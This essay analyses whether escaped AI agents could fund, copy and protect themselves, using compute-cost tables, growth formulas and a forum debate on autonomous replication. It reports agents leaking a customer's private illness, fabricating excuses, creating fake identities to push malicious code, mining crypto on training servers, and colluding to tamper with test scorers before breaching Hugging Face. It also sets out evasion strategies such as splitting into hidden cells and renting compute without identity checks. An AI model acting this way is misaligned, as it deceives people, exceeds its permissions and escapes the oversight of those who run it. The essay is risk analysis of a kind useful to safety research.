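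The users' campaign is not evidence that GPT-4o wanted to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its retirement, which could happen whether or not the model aims for it. In November 2026, users petitioned to keep a ChatGPT voice mode (*Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, 2026), although a voice setting cannot recruit supporters. There would be better evidence that a model had sought followers if logs showed it urging many users, unprompted, to campaign for it.

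Supporters were also much less interested in the demand that would have helped a model keep running without OpenAI. A separate petition for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, which would let other people run copies, had only 472 signatures by October, about one for every 50 on the main petition.

A small following can still be valuable. One admirer sent Truth Terminal $50,000. An agent seeking human allies might need only a few people as committed as those at the vigil. But the campaigners were asking a company to keep selling a legal product, and it is unclear how many would have signed a lease for an escaped copy or hidden it from the police.

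### A refund after the deadline

Institutions are harder to move than individuals, partly because several people often have to agree. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If three officials who opposed a request all had to approve it, and an agent could win over each of them as easily as it did those volunteers, its chance of persuading all three would be

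0.48³ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. Officials also have to follow rules that they may be unable to change, however good the argument.

In October 2026, Vals AI published an experiment by Matilda Glynn-Henley, an independent AI safety researcher, on how agents deal with such rules. Six models acted as assistants to an invented customer who had paid £350 for a train from London to Glasgow that the operator then cancelled. She was a week past the 28-day deadline for claiming a refund. According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, she told the agents to "keep trying anything you think of" and said she would do nothing herself.

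Six AI agents trying to get a train ticket refund could search the web and send emails for up to 12 simulated weeks, but none of them got the refund. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in the first 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of one member of parliament. It stopped because it had used up its allowance of 40 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), according to IT之家's *研究人员让 6 款 AI 智能体尝试“追回火车票退款”，暴露模型使用激进方式执行任务风险*. Claude Fable 5.1 found a private email about the illness of the customer's mother, told five organisations about the illness and wrongly gave it as the reason for the late claim. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages in the 12 weeks.

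The bank received 152 messages from the six agents but never opened a dispute. Much of the correspondence was about verifying the customer's identity. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses, such as that she was abroad or had no phone signal. More persuasive emails would probably not have helped, because the agents could not pass the identity check without her.

However, another AI model wrote all the institutions' replies, and no real organisation received a message, as the Russian site iXBT explains in *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет*. The experiment is therefore evidence of what agents do when an institution refuses them, but almost no evidence of how real institutions would respond. A real bank might have stopped reading the emails, or a real train company might have paid £350 to end the correspondence.

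The set-up may also have encouraged the agents to write more, because the simulated recipients answered quickly and the system automatically prompted agents to continue when they finished a session. Glynn-Henley ran each model only once, so the differences between the models may be partly due to chance.

### A software maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an agent put pressure on a real person during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the open internet. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

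In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after such a project, has to approve changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to accept the code.

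This is better evidence of how an institution responds than the refund experiment, because the maintainer was real and had not agreed to take part. The false identities did not work, but AISI says that in several cases the attempt came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on people being alert. An agent that approaches a thousand projects needs only one careless maintainer. A project like this is also an exception to the calculation about three officials, since persuading one person may be enough to put code on the computers of everyone who uses the project.

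The test conditions limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

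AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. This was enough to end the agent's campaign because the agent had been running on the institute's computers throughout.

### Scarce attention and private conversations

Sceptics can argue that persuasive skill matters little without an audience. The seven agents that each had $300 sent a total of 2,797 emails without making a sale. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how convincing it is. They add that conversations as long as those in their experiments would be hard to arrange outside a paid study.

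British institutions already receive a great deal of text written by AI. A caseworker for one MP said "half the emails we receive are some form of AI", according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), and complaints to councils have grown from about two pages to about 20. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) calls it "agentic flooding" when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Infobae's *Cómo la IA está quebrando al Estado británico* (2026) reports that the backlog in employment tribunals grew by 55 percent in a year, largely because of claims people made with AI.

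A flood of submissions can slow an institution down without making it do what the sender wants, but it can sometimes win money by making refusal expensive. One company founder told the Guardian they expected to spend about £30,000 on a tribunal case against a former employee who was using AI. Some employers would rather settle than pay such costs. An AI agent could write such a claim for a person but could not bring one itself.

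Institutions are also considering ways to filter what they receive, including word limits, standard forms and AI tools that summarise complaints, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. The law limits how much they can filter. The British regulator for freedom of information requests says public bodies must answer requests drafted by AI, although they may refuse repeated or organised ones.

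Filters also make mistakes. The Indian Railways ticketing site blocks about 46 percent of its traffic as suspected bots. Kawale (2026) describes in *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* how the site rejected his agent 30 times, although it was using his own account to buy him a ticket. The agent got through 11 minutes after booking opened and still found a seat.

Filters work best against many messages sent to one place, such as 50 emails to an MP's office about one refund. They would do little against an agent that held private conversations with many different people, because no outsider can see that a million people have each had a chat that favoured the same policy. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) points out that AI systems can talk without tiring for as long as the other person likes, often more cheaply than a human could.

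Opinion polls might not reveal it either. If people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the change between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The 1.9-point effect that remained after several months would be hard to distinguish from noise, even if the agent had talked to everyone in the country.

An agent with only internet access would struggle to reach as many people as popular chatbots do. Hundreds of millions of people talk to those chatbots every week, but the companies that control the models could search their records for attempts to sway users. An escaped agent would have to reach people through accounts that platforms can close. To benefit from a change in opinion, it would also need an institution to act, for example by approving a contract or dropping an investigation, and other people could then ask why.

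## Getting compute and growing by reinvestment

An agent has to be running on a computer to earn, hire or persuade. A sponsor can supply the machines, or pay a developer such as OpenAI for access to a model. To keep running without a sponsor, an agent has to copy its own weights onto machines that it rents or steals. If it earns more than the machines cost, it can rent more of them, run more copies and earn more. Proponents expect this loop to turn a small operation into a large one, while sceptics expect it to stall or attract the police.

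### What it costs to run, copy and train

The H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, is a common yardstick for the price of compute. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price customers were paying in mid-October at $2.74 an hour per processor, and the median advertised price at $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October and now asks $9.50 for the newer B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

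The number of processors an agent needs depends mainly on the size of its model, because the processors' memory has to hold all the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a small model with 30 billion weights, at one byte each, fits on a single H100 and costs about $66 a day to run. The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, but a model with 10 trillion weights would take up 10,000 gigabytes and need about 160 H100s, in 20 servers of eight, at a cost of about $10,500 a day.

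Many agents can share one set of weights, which lowers the large model's cost per agent. If the servers exchange about 32 kilobytes per token and their connections carry a gigabyte a second, the connections can handle about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the servers could support 300 agents that each process 50 tokens a second, for about $1.46 an hour per agent. But an agent could not start with one cheap copy of the model, because running even one would cost the full $438 an hour.

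Copying takes very few resources by comparison. At a gigabyte a second, the small model takes half a minute to transfer and the large one just under three hours. It is harder to get the weights and find somewhere to run them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on guarded servers, and an agent that uses such a model through the internet has no access to them. Renting a new machine may be easier than getting the weights, since models handled cloud rental well in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

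Training a successor from scratch is far more expensive. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models that took more than 10²⁶ basic operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training project might get 40 percent of that. The project would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million processor-hours,

which would cost about $190 million at the transaction price, before any failed experiments. An agent could instead retrain an existing open-weight model. If that took a thousandth of the computation, it would cost about $190,000, but the result would probably be a modest improvement on a model that everyone else could also download.

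Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough power to run about 676,000 H100s if each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

| Purpose | H100s | Cost at $2.74 an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Run a small model (30 billion weights) | 1 | $66 a day |
| Run a large model (10 trillion weights) | 160 | $10,500 a day |
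| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months | about 32,000 | $190 million in total |
| Use as much power as Colossus 2 | about 676,000 | $44 million a day |

An agent at the bottom of firm scale, with an income of $10 million a year, could rent about 400 H100s if it spent all its income on them. At the top of firm scale, with $1 billion a year, it could rent about 42,000, or 6 percent of the number in the last row. The gap in computing capacity is wider than this, because the newest sites use processors that do more computation per watt. An agent that prospered by renting compute could therefore afford to train a serious model long before it could rival the largest owners of compute.

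Rents have also been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and H200 rents 160 percent. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Processors normally get cheaper with age, so an agent that planned its growth around falling prices would have badly underestimated its costs in 2026.

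### How fast a fund can grow

Suppose an agent spends its whole fund on running costs every month and takes in *m* dollars for each dollar spent. A fund of *F* dollars then reaches a target of *T* dollars after

log(*T* ÷ *F*) ÷ log(*m*)

months. If *m* is exactly 1, the agent is self-funding and never grows. If *m* is below 1, its fund shrinks until it can no longer pay for a machine, and it dies out.

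The table starts with the $300 that Bottleneck Labs gave each of its agents and sets a target of $10 million. It also shows the chance that an agent lasts long enough to reach the target if it faces a fixed monthly risk of losing everything, for example because a cloud company closes its account and an exchange freezes its coins.

| Return on each dollar (*m*) | Months to reach $10 million | Chance of lasting, 5% monthly risk | Chance of lasting, 1% monthly risk |
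|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 213 | 0.002% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 57 | 5% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 26 | 27% | 77% |
| 2 | 15 | 46% | 86% |

With a higher return, the agent grows faster and spends less time exposed to the risk. The target also favours the sceptics, because it is higher than firm scale requires. An agent that spends $10 million a month at *m* = 1.2 takes in $144 million a year, and it would have passed the bottom of firm scale about 15 months earlier.

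Growth by reinvestment depends on *m*, and nobody has measured a value above 1 for an agent that found its own customers. The seven agents that made no sales had an *m* of zero. *m* can also change even if the agent stays the same. If compute is the agent's only cost, a 35 percent rise in compute rents lowers an *m* of 1.2 to 0.89, so growth stops and the agents gradually die out.

Starting is harder than the formula implies, because an agent has to rent a whole machine big enough to run its model. At $2.74 an hour, $300 pays for about 109 hours of one H100, so an agent with a small model could run for less than four hours a day over a month. The large model would use up the $300 in 41 minutes. An agent might therefore have to start with a weak model, which is likely to have a low *m*, or with stolen compute.

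### Separate copies and shared risks

An agent can reduce the risk of losing everything by dividing itself into separate operations, each with its own accounts, machines and cryptocurrency. If ten operations each have a 5 percent monthly risk of closure and fail independently, the chance that all ten close in the same month is about one in ten trillion. The surviving operations can pay to replace what was lost.

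Losses still slow the network's growth. On average, it loses 5 percent of its money every month, so an *m* of 1.2 becomes an effective 1.14, and growing from $300 to $10 million takes about 79 months, compared with 57 for a single operation lucky enough to avoid losses. With *m* at 2, the delay is only about a month. With *m* below about 1.05, the network loses money faster than it earns it and dies out, however many copies it has.

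The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because copies of one model behave alike and payments between them leave a trail. If the whole network has a 1 percent chance each month of being exposed by a single discovery, its chance of lasting 79 months is about 45 percent. Using different models and methods would lower the shared risk, but the agent would then have to work out many ways to make money.

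A network also has to pay for each operation's compute separately. Ten operations with small models cost about $660 a day, which a modest business could afford. Ten with the large model cost more than $100,000 a day, so an agent that needs a frontier model to be competitive cannot run many separate operations until it is already rich.

### Customers run out and people notice

The formula assumes that the agent can always find another profitable use for its money, but most markets are limited. Suppose every dollar returns $1.20 until the agent is spending $100,000 a month, and any spending beyond that returns nothing. The agent reaches this limit after about 32 months and makes a profit of $20,000 a month from then on. Saving up $10 million would take another 41 years. Tegmark's Prometheus reached such a limit on Mechanical Turk and got past it by moving into entertainment. A real agent would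 need a series of new businesses, each large enough to absorb the profits of the one before.

Competitors can lower the return even in a large market, as Tegmark warned. Companies that run agents lawfully can rent the same processors and sell the same services, which raises the cost of compute and lowers the price of the services until a dollar of compute earns about a dollar. An escaped agent would then need some advantage over these companies. It might pay no tax and ignore the law, but it would also have to spend money on hiding, and customers who wanted a contract would prefer its competitors.

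Growth also makes an agent easier to find. A single rented server looks like any other customer's, but an operation that spends millions of dollars a month has suppliers, staff and a power bill, so more people have a reason to ask who is behind it. In the next table, the monthly risk of total loss rises with the size of the fund, and *m* is 1.2. The risk figures are invented.

| Size of the fund | Monthly risk | Months at this size | Chance of getting through |
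|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to $10,000 | 0.5% | 19 | 91% |
| $10,000 to $1 million | 2% | 25 | 60% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 10% | 13 | 26% |

The agent has a better than even chance of reaching $1 million, but only about a 14 percent chance of reaching $10 million. An agent whose main goal was survival would be better off if it stopped growing or divided into many operations of less than $1 million each. Dividing gives up some of the benefits of size. A data centre's work runs more slowly when it is spread over a hundred rented servers, and training a large model needs thousands of processors with fast connections in one place.

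### The debate over autonomous replication

These considerations are central to a debate that Segerie (2024) started on an online forum for AI safety researchers with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Autonomous replication and adaptation means that an AI system acquires resources, copies itself from machine to machine and adapts to obstacles. Segerie called for a nonproliferation treaty and thought the world might be approaching a point of no return.

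The post argues that once such a system could pay for its own processors, people would have to remove it from every machine, because a single surviving copy could spread again. Resetting the large cloud companies' machines would not be enough, since anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could restart the system. The post puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 60 percent if a system could hide, resist shutdown and keep adapting, but says early versions would probably be stupid enough for people to stop.

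A critic answered that an escaped system would operate at the fringes of society, constantly fending off attempts to find it. To remain relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading developers improved their models, with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend large sums of money, it would have to deceive the police as well. The critic was more worried about the millions of AI systems that people would be using deliberately, some of them for sensitive work. The critic also said that researchers had first proposed replication as a convenient test of ability, not as the main danger.

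Another participant suggested that rogue agents would have vast amounts of skilled labour. The critic replied that more labour would make an operation easier to detect, and that although crime is hard to prevent, payments for compute are fairly easy to stop.

Someone else responded with a narrower claim, that it would be hard to shut down every rogue operation run by AI systems of roughly human ability. Shops and small cloud companies around the world sell or rent powerful processors without tracking them. An agent could get them through hired intermediaries or front companies and work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even at great expense. Another commenter reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check.

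The anecdote is only one case, but it suggests that the two sides had different purchases in mind. Those three servers would be a small order, costing about $66 an hour at the current price. Stopping every such order would mean checking the customers of many sellers in many countries. But few companies could fill an order for 32,000 processors, and they would want to know who was going to pay. So governments could probably cut rogue agents off from the compute needed to train a frontier model, while leaving them enough to run small ones.

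The participants agreed more than their tone suggests. The defender of the narrow claim expected that governments could limit the size of rogue operations, and did not claim that such operations could take even 5 percent of the world's AI processors. The critic accepted that a superintelligence could evade its pursuers and improve itself at the same time. Neither expected rogue agents of roughly human ability to match lawful developers who kept advancing at full speed.

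An agent that started with 400 H100s and increased that number by 20 percent a month would overtake a fixed stock of 676,000 in less than three and a half years, or in about five years if the owner of the larger stock doubled it every year. The argument that the agent could never catch up therefore depends on its growth slowing as it ran short of customers and attracted attention. Such a slowdown is plausible, since no illegal organisation has grown at that pace for years and stayed hidden, but it depends on markets and policing as much as on compute.

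The participants disagreed most about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. Rogue agents could keep improving while lawful developers waited, and one participant guessed that powerful AI systems at large might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. The critic thought that a world able to organise a slowdown could also restrain the rogue agents. This argument is only partly convincing, because governments can slow frontier development mainly by supervising a few large companies with known addresses. Eliminating rogue agents would require them to find thousands of small installations whose owners might not know what was running on them.

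When the debate resumed in 2026, it focused on stolen compute. An optimist pointed out that processors able to run frontier models are too valuable for their owners to neglect. At current prices, an owner loses about $24,000 a year in rent on each H100 that a thief is using. Older machines get less attention, but they can run only small models, which defenders with better models should be able to beat. The optimist forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 percent of the world's compute for running AI.

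Others replied that the thief gets its compute free while the defender has to pay, and that many companies leave even well-known weaknesses unrepaired. One computer security worker estimated that two out of three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. That estimate is probably too high, since the companies that call for help are often already under attack. If it is even half right, small models would have plenty of machines to run on. At a site with as many H100s as Colossus 2's power could run, even 1 percent would be 6,760 processors, which would rent for about $440,000 a day.

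### Training processors diverted to mining

The unauthorised cryptocurrency mining by ROME, an experimental agent, is the best-documented case of an agent using processors for something nobody had requested. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, its developers found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations early one morning from the servers training the agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some consisted of attempts to reach internal systems.

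The developers first suspected a mistake in their settings or an outside attack. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the developers' control over the server. Its tasks required none of this. The developers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well.

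The case supports the claim that an agent may seek resources without instructions, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can acquire them. ROME's developers had given it access to the processors, so it did not have to find, rent or break into them. The report's account of the incident does not say how many processors ROME diverted, how much it mined or who could have spent the coins. An agent needs a wallet it controls and a plan for spending the coins before mining can pay for its next server.

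The developers noticed nothing wrong in the training results, but the firewall flagged the traffic. This is encouraging for defenders, because mining and remote connections require an agent to communicate with the outside world, as does almost any other way of turning stolen compute into money. However, a more careful agent might disguise its traffic as ordinary work, and even in this case, according to the report, the developers did not recognise the cause until they had compared several sets of records.

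### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents' abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had set the agents hacking challenges in separate test environments. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

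The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it. Some agents sought solutions to particular tasks, and others sought shared infrastructure or login details. These are resources, but the agents sought them to pass a test, not to build an independent business.

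The finding about motives is fairly good evidence, but the three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

The attack shows that a large group of agents can coordinate for days without a human organiser. The agents divided up the research, and some deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. Yudkowsky's chess example raised doubts about whether people can work together, and the attack partly answers the same doubt about copies. It also makes shared risk look worse for an agent trying to hide, because a message board connecting 1,200 copies gives an investigator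 a record of them all.

It is much weaker evidence that agents can acquire compute, because OpenAI paid for the processors on which all 1,200 agents ran and could switch them off.

The agents also did not keep what they reached. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they gained unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July, after about two and a half days. The company then removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the affected machines, according to SecurityBrief UK.

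The agents lasted longer inside the company that was running them. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July, as Greenblatt notes. An agent may therefore find it easier to keep resources where people expect it to use a lot of compute than on a stranger's machines, where its presence alone is suspicious. Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems might use their own developer's servers as a headquarters fits this better than a story about escape does.

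The length of time an agent can keep a machine matters as much as its ability to break in. If it holds each stolen machine for *L* days on average and uses each to capture *r* new ones a day, its holdings grow only when

*r* × *L* > 1.

An agent that captured one new machine a day from each machine it held would grow quickly if it kept each one for two and a half days. If owners took back their machines after only 12 hours, the same agent would die out, even though its attacks were just as skilful. A rented machine usually stays available as long as someone pays the bill, so an agent with money might prefer to rent, but it would then have to find a seller who did not check its identity.

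## Physical limits on what online wealth can buy

Suppose an agent has found customers, got past the banks' checks and now controls a company with $1 billion a year to spend, the top of firm scale. It can pay a supplier in seconds, but what it buys may take years to arrive. Somebody also has to agree to sell to the company, connect it to the grid or give it a permit. They may refuse because another customer came first, even if they don't suspect that the client is an AI.

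### Chips

Taiwan's TSMC makes most leading AI processors, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. In June 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The shortage continued into the autumn. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's most advanced production lines and its capacity for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

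A chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to Wei, as quoted by SemiWiki. Wei was answering questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-making project, and has an interest in discouraging competitors. But TSMC faces the same delay, even though it plans to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. The agent would have to save all its income for more than fifty years to match that year's investment.

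Taking chipmaking capacity from other buyers would be quicker than building more. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years. It also calculates that TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors by giving up a quarter of the smartphone chips it starts on one advanced process. That is more than the number of older H100s the largest data centre has the power to run. A rich buyer could therefore get a large number of processors without building anything, if TSMC and Nvidia chose to serve it.

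The buyer would pay extra for chip packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a report that customers who want more than their allocation may pay up to 25 percent more. Some chipmaking tools now take eight months to arrive. TSMC aims to raise its packaging capacity from about 106,000 wafers (the discs on which it makes chips) a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, so the shortage could ease. But memory is scarce too, and a new customer would be competing with companies that have bought chips for decades.

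An agent at the scale of a firm can avoid the queue for new processors by renting existing ones. The shortage matters more to an agent that wants to own its processors so that a rental provider can't switch them off.

### Electricity and buildings

A thousand H100s and their cooling use about 1.4 megawatts, and an existing data centre may have that much spare power. A site with 100,000 H100s would use 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The local electricity company would have to agree to supply it, and might need to build new lines or a substation first. Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* lists power among the shortages that now hold back the chip industry.

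The agent could generate its own electricity, but it would need land, a permit, and a manufacturer with turbines or solar panels to sell. Smaller sites would be easier to supply with power but worse for training a large model.

TSMC's expansion in the United States shows that money does little to shorten some delays. The company plans to invest $165 billion there, and it has a legal identity, a long record and the best-known technology in its industry. Thubron reports that it will still struggle to meet its goal of putting 30 percent of its most advanced capacity in the country, because environmental permits are late and workers are scarce. A data centre is much simpler than a chip plant, so the agent would probably face shorter delays. However, a permit application usually names an owner and gives neighbours a chance to object, which is a problem for an agent that is trying to hide.

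### Laboratory work and the limits of intelligence

An agent that wanted new medicines, materials or weapons would need experiments, and some run at a fixed speed. Dario Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario, by contrast, allows about a week for everything. The agent would also need the consent of a laboratory's managers and, for human trials, of regulators and volunteers.

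Amodei, who is chief executive of Anthropic, gives five reasons why greater intelligence may bring smaller gains than one might expect:

1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
2. **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. **Complexity.** Nobody can predict some chaotic systems far ahead, and a far better mind would see only a little further.
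4. **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments hold back many things that are technically possible.
5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Unlike the others, the fourth limit depends on what the AI wants. Amodei describes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people, and he sets aside the case of one that does. An AI willing to do either would be limited only where somebody enforced the rules.

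Amodei expects AI to have enormous effects, even though the list seems to support the sceptics. The system he imagines has no body and works only through the interfaces available to a remote worker, but it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Millions of copies would work at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks they could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often as scientists do now.

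His evidence is that a small number of researchers make many of the important discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. A better thinker might have saved most of that time.

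This is a good reason to doubt that laboratory waiting times set the pace of all science. It is less relevant to an agent without a sponsor, because Amodei assumes that laboratories will cooperate openly with the AI. He also expects the limits to be most severe at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, but an agent that might lose everything next month may not be able to wait.

### Security against seizure

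An agent can move bitcoin to a new wallet in minutes, but it can't move a factory. The risk of losing the factory builds up during construction, before it has produced anything. The next table uses Wei's estimate of three to five years from the start of work to full output, with invented figures for the monthly risk of loss.

| Monthly risk of seizure | Chance of keeping the plant for three years | Chance of keeping it for five years |
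|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 55% |
| 5% | 16% | 5% |

Money can buy guards and lawyers, which help against burglars and weak legal claims, but no guard company can lawfully resist police who arrive with a court order. For lasting protection, the agent would need either a government willing to shelter it or enough force to deter a hostile one. Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" depends on one or the other.

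The agent could not buy this kind of protection on a predictable schedule. A government that badly wanted the agent's inventions might offer it within weeks, while others might never offer it. A government that protected the agent could also use its army to seize the factory at any time.

### How much work needs no hands

An agent can sell to a very large market before it runs into these limits. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every American occupation by whether people could do it at home, and found that 37 percent of jobs could be done entirely from home and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. They applied the same classification to 85 other countries and found lower shares in poorer ones.

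American employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so 46 percent of wages is at least $4.6 trillion. An agent that earned 1 percent of that share would take in at least $46 billion, far more than firm scale requires. The size of the market would not stop an agent from becoming very rich, although prices would fall if many AI systems offered the same work.

The figure probably overstates what is open to a digital-only agent. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard 37 percent as an upper bound. They also measured which jobs people could do from home during a pandemic, when employers and customers accepted arrangements they might otherwise have refused. Most of the wages from these jobs go to employees whose employers know who they are.

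Epoch AI used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a large American database of occupations, and classed 34 percent of them as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. An agent could therefore do part of many jobs but all of far fewer, so many employers would still need a person for the remaining tasks.

### What happens when remote work becomes cheap

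Complements are things that are useful mainly in combination. In Amodei's example, an air force gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. If remote and physical work are complements, a huge supply of cheap remote work makes physical work the bottleneck. Dingel and Neiman, writing for the economists' network CEPR, warned that such links between jobs make it hard to convert their figures into a share of output.

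Epoch AI estimates the effect with a standard formula from economics. If *R* is the amount of remote work and *N* the amount of physical work, both measured relative to today's level, then output relative to today's is

*Y* = [0.34 × *R*^ρ + 0.66 × *N*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The number ρ depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). An elasticity below 1 means the two replace each other poorly, and a high elasticity means they do so easily.

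Take an elasticity of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and suppose that remote work increases a hundredfold while physical work stays the same:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.34 ÷ 100 + 0.66) ≈ 1.51.

A hundred times as much remote work raises output by only about half. Any further increase would add almost nothing, because the physical work keeps output below 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.52, times its starting level. A higher elasticity gives a very different result.

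| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the remote work | Output with 100 times the remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times today's | 1.5 times today's |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 |

Epoch AI also assumes that half of the people who lose remote jobs move to physical work. This raises output in the most pessimistic case to about 1.9 times today's level, hence Epoch AI's claim that the economy would double. It thinks the economy is more likely to grow more than tenfold, with an elasticity of 10.

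The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of elasticity, and the evidence for a high value is weak. Epoch AI relies partly on the pandemic, when about a third of American workers moved to remote work and the economy shrank by only about 9 percent. But government spending supported the economy during that period. More importantly, people who could work at home did so while others kept the warehouses and power stations running. The pandemic changed where office work was done, so it doesn't show that more office work can replace physical labor.

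Its other main evidence is research on how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, which suggests an elasticity of around 4. This may be a poor guide too, because many skilled workers, such as surgeons and electricians, work with their hands. The low value of 0.5 is no better supported, since Epoch AI borrowed it from studies of food and other goods.

The formula also describes a whole economy, but a single agent can hire builders away from other employers. An agent at firm scale would place orders small enough for this to work, and a shortage would mainly raise its costs. An agent at strategic scale would have much more trouble, because it might want more electricians or chip plants than other buyers could give up.

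### AI directing human workers

Money might buy more physical work if AI could make each worker more productive. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI will transform physical production in three stages. It will first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots, and eventually control atomic-scale machinery. The first stage needs no advances in robotics, so it could begin while robots are still scarce.

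In one scenario, workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch what each person did, give advice in real time and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project. It could also use the recordings to find better ways to run a whole factory.

They estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

- Advice could bring ordinary workers close to the level of the best, for a gain of about 2 times.
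- Better planning could bring ordinary firms close to the level of the best, for a gain of about 3 times.
- People whose office jobs had disappeared could move to manual work, for a gain of about 2 times.

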